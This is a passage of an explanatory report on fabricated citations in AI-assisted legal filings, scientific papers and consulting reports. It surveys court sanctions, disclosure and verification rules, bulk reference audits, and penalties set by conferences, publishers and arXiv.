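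Harm to the other side mostly affects the fee award. Judges usually limit the award to the work the misconduct caused. In *Whiting*, the judges awarded all the fees because the problems affected almost the whole appeal. Harm to the lawyer's own client can matter too. Howe's errors delayed a prisoner's appeal, and the judges considered this worse because the court had appointed him to represent someone who couldn't afford a lawyer.

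The effect of experience is harder to assess. The barrister in *Ayinde* benefited from having very little experience, while the judges in *Farris* noted that Howe, who had practised for 40 years without discipline, appeared to have no earlier record of such misconduct. A position of public trust can count against a lawyer. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former government lawyer knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations and was then less than candid about it. The court thought this would normally justify a serious sanction, but only issued a public reprimand because of the damage already done to his career.

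### Local lawyers who didn't write the brief

A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a US court for a single case if a local lawyer joins them. In *Couvrette*, Clarke made the local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, pay 15% of the defendants' fees, or $14,205.66, although Murphy hadn't signed the briefs with the false citations.

The local rule required "meaningful" participation. Murphy argued that this was vague and that nobody had told him to check Brigandi's work. But Clarke had warned the lawyers about earlier breaches and suggested that Murphy help prevent more. Murphy also had serious concerns about Brigandi but didn't review his work before it was filed. In the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), Clarke accepted that local counsel doesn't ordinarily have to verify a colleague's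 citations, but he objected that Murphy had done almost nothing beyond lending his name and bar number.

A federal judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers behind a brief had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The local lawyer explained that he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

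Accepting responsibility probably helped the Delaware lawyer, but he also had just one rushed filing, while Murphy ignored a warning and stayed out of the case for months. The Mississippi judge was less forgiving of local lawyers who signed in a similar role. In an order quoted in 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*, she called her case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubber-stamp".

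### Penalties other than fines

A $5,000 fine may matter little to a large firm, so judges often turn to other measures. The mildest is an order to supply copies of every authority cited, which forces lawyers to find the cases and lets the court check them. Clarke ordered Murphy to attach the sanctions decision to any future request to sponsor an outside lawyer in the district, so the next judge will know about it. In the Connecticut case involving hidden white text, the judge revoked the plaintiff's permission to file electronically.

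Striking out a filing removes the false material but may leave the client without an argument. Dismissal is a harsher sanction and can punish a client who did nothing wrong. In *Couvrette*, Clarke justified dismissal partly by Joanne Couvrette's apparent role in drafting the briefs. He could end the plaintiffs' case even though Rule 11 didn't allow him to fine them for their lawyer's legal arguments. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida court dismissed four cases but allowed the plaintiffs to sue again, and made their lawyer pay $85,567.75 in fees.

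Some judges doubt that fines work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner spotted false citations in two motions by three lawyers defending a former Alabama prison commissioner. The lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had invented the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded them and removed them from the case. She reasoned that a fine doesn't reflect the danger to the justice system and has little effect if the client, here a state agency, keeps paying the same lawyer.

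Judges can make these errors too, but Rule 11 doesn't cover judges, and an appeal can correct a ruling without penalising the judge who signed it. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled an injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes and moved the case to another judge. The original judge's orders had cited invented parties, false quotations and a case that didn't exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

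### People who represent themselves

People without lawyers account for more than half of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Rule 11 applies to them too, but judges usually give them more chances. Ankur Doshi of the Oregon State Bar told OPB that they often don't know AI is inventing cases. In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*, a Michigan judge warned the defendant to verify his citations, then fined him $2,900 after his later filings contained more errors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

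Courts lose this patience when a litigant keeps filing false citations. In *Obi v. Cook County*, an Illinois judge fined a plaintiff $5,000 and struck out her motion over hallucinations described in a Volokh Conspiracy headline (2026) as "egregious, repeated, and ongoing". A federal court in California dismissed *Mojtabavi v. Blinken* after the plaintiff ignored a warning and submitted more false citations, as Longo, Kirk and colleagues report in *Courts Demonstrate Growing Willingness to Sanction Courtroom Misuse of AI*. Dismissal is less unfair here than when a lawyer files the false citations, because the person who loses the claim also filed them.

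It is also difficult to fine someone who can't afford the court's filing fee. In *Jarrus v. Governor*, a Michigan judge asked two such plaintiffs how much they spent on AI. One paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT, and the judge took this as evidence that he could afford at least a small penalty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions* (2025). This reasoning answers the objection that he couldn't pay, but a penalty of $240, a year's subscription, would cover little of an opponent's time.

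According to TechSpot, a study found that self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days in 2025 than before AI. The researchers flagged more than 18% of a sample of 2026 complaints as probably containing AI-written text. Much of this may be legitimate use by people who previously couldn't put a claim together, and Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit has written that AI holds "great promise" for access to justice. Punishing every first mistake severely could frighten off people with good claims, but if courts never do so, opponents bear the cost of those mistakes.

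### Disclosure, bans and verification

Since a Texas judge, Brantley Starr, issued the first standing order on AI in 2023, hundreds of American judges have written or changed their own rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). The main approaches answer different questions:

| Approach | What the filer must do | What the judge learns |
|---|---|---|
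| Disclosure | State whether AI helped with the filing | Which tool to be suspicious of |
| Ban | Not use AI | Nothing, unless someone breaks the rule and gets caught |
| Verification | Check the authorities, whatever tool produced them | That the filer has promised to check, if the rule requires a certificate |

The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, issued by a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, banned AI in preparing any filing but exempted legal databases and search engines such as Google and Bing. The exemption shows how hard it is to define which tools to ban, because a lawyer could copy a false citation from an AI answer on Google or Westlaw and argue that the order allowed it.

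Judge Reggie Walton in Washington, DC, permits AI but requires every statement of fact and law to be complete and accurate, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these orders. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* requires anyone who uses AI to check that each case exists, that it contains the words quoted from it, and that any paraphrase is reasonable given what the case decided. The third check would catch *Pell*, the imaginary ferry decision that contradicted the brief citing it. The required checks don't include whether a later court has overruled a cited case.

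The best argument for rules that mention AI is that people read them, including those filing a lawsuit without a lawyer, who may never have heard of Rule 11 but can follow three instructions on a court's website. The Oregon notice cites *Powell v. Employment Department*, in which one such person's false citations came from online search engines and AI. Requiring a certificate also makes people pause before filing, and a false certificate is easier to punish as dishonesty than a careless citation.

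Opponents of disclosure rules argue that existing rules already require lawyers to check their citations. Disclosure doesn't show whether a citation is real, and it puts careful users under suspicion while people who lie about using AI escape it. Different rules in neighbouring courtrooms also create technical breaches unrelated to accuracy. The Fifth Circuit proposed an AI certificate for lawyers in 2023 and dropped it in 2024 after objections. It was still able to sanction the lawyer in *Fletcher* without one.

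I think verification rules are better justified, provided they cover all citations. Sobel and his co-authors found that about 6% of citations were defective even before generative AI, so a rule limited to AI would miss many errors. A court can still prominently give AI as its reason for reminding people to check.

### Do sanctions deter?

In *Whiting*, the judges cited the "continuous stream" of similar cases as proof that smaller fines had been inadequate. Such cases are frequent. *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 in federal courts in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But case counts also depend on how much lawyers use AI and how often courts detect errors, so they can't show whether smaller fines deterred anyone. There could have been even more cases without any sanctions. The later fall in new entries in Charlotin's database doesn't show that sanctions worked,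 either.

Being ordered to pay clearly didn't deter everyone. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against MyPillow's founder, the judge questioned a lawyer about AI use and ordered $6,000 in sanctions in 2025. In March 2026, she found citation problems in another defence brief and wrote that her earlier measures seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a self-represented plaintiff who had been ordered to pay $66,000 in legal fees filed a 456-page appeal brief that reused at least two motions the trial judge had criticised for hallucinations.

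A lawyer's second case doesn't always mean that deterrence failed, though, because the lawyer may have filed both briefs before any court noticed the first. Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* reports that a Mississippi judge recognised this and declined to add sanctions for errors made around the same time as others that a court had already punished.

Fines on Oregon's scale also look small beside the cost of checking. Clarke worried that a lawyer who knows the price of a fake case may decide it is worth paying. Suppose a citation has a 2% chance of being invented, a court notices 10% of invented citations, and the fine is $500. The expected fine for leaving one citation unchecked is

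$$0.02\times0.10\times\$500=\$1$$

Ten minutes of checking by a lawyer who charges $300 an hour costs $50. On these invented figures, the penalty would have to reach $25,000 per fake citation to justify checking on its own. If courts caught 80% of fakes, about $3,100 would be enough. The total bill in *Couvrette* was roughly $4,800 for each false case or quotation, so penalties of that size could deter a calculating lawyer only if detection were very likely.

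Most lawyers probably don't calculate like this. Many of those caught seem to have believed the citations were real, and a penalty can't deter someone from a risk they don't know about. Publicity about sanctions may do more to help these lawyers than the size of the penalties. It would also help if courts routinely ran automated checks, which would make detection more likely and could catch an invented case before a judge spends time on it.

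Researchers could get better evidence by following lawyers after their first false citation and comparing those who were warned with those who were fined or suspended. Judges punish lawyers who behaved worse more harshly, so a simple comparison could make severe sanctions look useless even if they worked. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing similar cases before and after a court adopted a penalty scale like Oregon's. No published study seems to have done so yet.

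## False citations in research, consulting and other professions

No opposing lawyer looks up the references in a scientific paper or a consultant's report, and no judge demands an explanation for false ones. The person who notices a false reference may be someone listed in it as an author.

Early in 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that the International Dental Journal had published an article citing him. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that the cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to his work. Cabanac posted the error on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. One of the article's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the team had added a corrupted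 version by accident. The journal corrected the reference in March and left the article in place.

### Screening papers for references that don't exist

People find few of these errors by luck, so researchers and companies have begun screening papers in bulk. *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences. Software flagged 2,950 of them because a cited title matched nothing in the databases. The researchers checked by hand and found a false reference in only 295, 20 of them from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

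GPTZero, which sells detection software, audited more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Its staff checked every flagged reference, according to Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. GPTZero listed 100 false references from 53 papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of these references as completely invented and 27 as partly corrupted.

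Naddaf and Quill, reporting for Nature's news team, worked with Grounded AI, which also sells checking software. Its tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist, 22 turned out to be fine, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would contain a false reference.

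The largest of these audits, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta's *Fabricated citations* (The Lancet, May 2026), used AI to check 97.1 million references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to HealthDay. The researchers had validated their method on 500 records, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, said their letter described it in too little detail (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

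| Screening | Papers | Share with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three computational linguistics conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

### Two estimates for the same archive

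Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, didn't try to judge references one by one. They took 111 million references from three preprint servers and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and measured the share they couldn't match to any known title. Some references had always failed to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, but that share was steady until late 2022. They attribute the rise since then to AI. In simplified form,

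$$h_t=u_t-u_0$$

where $u_t$ is the unmatched share in month $t$, $u_0$ is the share before chatbots became common, and $h_t$ is the estimated share of hallucinated references. By August 2025, $h_t$ was 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The four collections together would have gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

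This method can't show which references are false, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But the rate was higher in papers whose abstracts looked AI-written, which supports AI use as the explanation.

Topaz and colleagues also studied PubMed Central. For the last quarter of 2025, they found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Their papers had about 39 checked references each, so the share of false references was

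$$\frac{51.3}{10{,}000\times 39}\approx 0.013\%$$

or about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for a few months earlier. According to a reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article, Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no working identifier. An invented paper is much less likely than a real one to have such an identifier, so many of the fakes may have been in the excluded group. The true rate probably lies somewhere between the two estimates.

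The evidence on whether journals catch these errors also seems to conflict. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. But Grounded AI says its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals later published, so their sample wouldn't include papers that journals rejected over their references. Journals may be fairly good at rejecting the worst manuscripts but poor at correcting the references in those they accept.

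### What counts as fabricated

Studies differ on whether a reference is fabricated if it gives the title and journal of a real article but lists three authors who had nothing to do with it. Topaz and colleagues wouldn't count it, because they define a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts such cases. *HalluCitation Matters* requires at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, to be wrong. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, proposes asking whether an average reader could work out in a reasonable time which paper was meant, which a reader could do here by searching for the title.

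A false reference also doesn't prove that the author used AI. *HalluCitation Matters* gives an example of a non-existent paper with its own entry in Google Scholar, which several authors had cited. Someone who copied that entry was careless but may not have used a chatbot. Jessica describes a friend who asked a model only to fix the formatting of correct references. The model added a paper that didn't exist and listed the friend as one of its authors.

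### Correct the paper or retract it?

Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the false references, such as one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. He prefers a correction when one or two false references are incidental to the paper. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

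The research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini make a similar distinction for misconduct. In a review article, the cited studies are the data, so citing studies that don't exist amounts to fabricating data. Topaz and colleagues found that review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers, so many of the cases fall into this stricter category.

After GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board said that the papers' contents were "not necessarily invalidated". Jessica objects that references are evidence, and that a conference wouldn't excuse a few made-up experimental results just because the rest of the paper was sound. Her argument is strongest where a paper relies on the source. A false reference in a list of background reading still shows that nobody checked it, but retracting the paper would remove findings that other researchers could use.

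Most papers have received neither remedy. ThePrint quotes Topaz as saying that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Many were recent, though, and some publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit.

### Penalties at conferences and publishers

Conferences can act faster than journals because they can reject a paper before it appears. ICLR announced in November 2025 that hallucinated references broke its Code of Ethics. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the 2026 conference and flagged 9,000. The organisers let rejected authors appeal. They wouldn't tell Nature how many papers they had rejected over false references, but the number is at most 779, the total ICLR reports for rule violations of all kinds.

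ACL went further in 2026, rejecting more than 100 accepted papers, all those in which a late check had found non-existent references. Its chairs acknowledged that some authors might have made travel plans. They applied the rule whether a person or a model had written the reference, and authors had to go through the normal resubmission process. Months earlier, *HalluCitation Matters*, a study of the same conference's earlier papers, had argued that authors shouldn't face immediate penalties.

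NeurIPS tells authors in its 2026 handbook that hallucinated citations violate its Code of Conduct. If ICML, another machine learning conference, considers a submission low-quality AI output, it may reject every paper by any of its authors, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. That announcement doesn't specifically mention false references.

Publishers' policies leave more room for judgement. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and doesn't allow them to be resubmitted.

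### arXiv's one-year suspension

arXiv, the largest preprint server, has the harshest of these penalties. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Hallucinated references are one example, and another is a leftover note from the chatbot. After the ban, authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted (404 Media). The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm each case and that authors can appeal.

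By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing the rule in slightly milder terms. He told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. The article doesn't include the number of people arXiv has suspended.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv had begun limiting how many papers each author could post, after submissions doubled in two years. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The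 arXiv preprints in Zhao and colleagues' study had about 30 references each, so 42,000 papers would contain roughly 1.26 million references. A checker with CiteAnchor's false alarm rate of about 1.9% would wrongly flag some 24,000 of these every month, and people would have to review them all.

The suspension is also likely to affect mostly newcomers. In Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data, papers with hallucinated references had senior authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than the senior authors on comparable papers. A year's suspension could seriously hurt someone looking for a first academic job.

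### False references in medical writing

False citations are much more common in experiments with chatbots than in audits of published papers. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, most often in the DOI. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on questions about neurocritical care, the treatment of patients with life-threatening brain conditions. Two raters checked 300 references and found that 28.3% didn't exist and 55.0% had some inaccuracy.

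These rates describe a chatbot's raw output. Even Zhao and colleagues' higher estimate for biomedical articles is about a hundredth of the 28.3%, so most authors must be either finding their references some other way or removing the false ones. The remaining errors can still do harm because doctors and clinical guideline writers often rely on reviews without reading every study behind them. Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated references.

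### Consulting and government reports

In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal employment department on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report credited one of his university's law professors with a book she had never written. It also cited non-existent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte admitted that some references and footnotes were wrong, but didn't say that AI had caused the errors. In a corrected version in October, the firm disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

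A month later, The Independent, a Canadian news site, reported false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte Canada wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador. The firm said it had used AI for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations.

The US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 sources didn't seem to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it. The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the links. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and didn't confirm that anyone had used AI. It replaced the report with a corrected version, and no one announced a penalty.

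Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references.

### An expert witness in Minnesota

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state submitted a statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't find one of his sources. Hancock then admitted that GPT-4o had produced two citations to non-existent articles and given the wrong authors for a third, but said he stood by his opinions.

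In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole statement and refused to accept a corrected one. She reasoned that Hancock had signed the statement under penalty of perjury and that the false citations, even if innocent, had destroyed his credibility with the court. Under Topaz's standard, a journal might have corrected three bad references in an otherwise sound article.

### Why penalties are less regular outside court

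The plaintiffs in *Kohls* had a strong reason to check Hancock's references, because discrediting him would weaken the state's evidence. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, and they gain nothing by checking a long reference list. A department that has commissioned a report may not want to find fault with it, since a serious flaw would raise questions about its own supervision. Rudge, Cabanac and the NOTUS reporters had no part in the work they exposed.

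A judge who finds false citations can demand an explanation, decide what happened and impose a penalty in the same case. A journal can correct or retract an article but usually leaves findings of misconduct to the author's university. Renee Hoch of the publisher PLOS told Retraction Watch that misconduct requires intent, which is for the institution to assess. Management consultants generally don't need a licence, so no professional body can suspend them as a bar can suspend a lawyer.

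This makes the remedies hard to compare by severity. Rejection is quick, but an author can often submit the corrected paper elsewhere. Retraction is public and permanent, but may come years later. A refund compensates the client, but not the people affected by a policy based on the report. A consulting firm would probably worry more about losing future contracts than about repaying one instalment, but that risk depends on whether the client wants to pursue the matter.

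Clients could adopt a measure used by courts and require consultants to supply a copy of every cited source before the final payment. Consultants would then have to find each source themselves, and clients could check the sources before paying in full.
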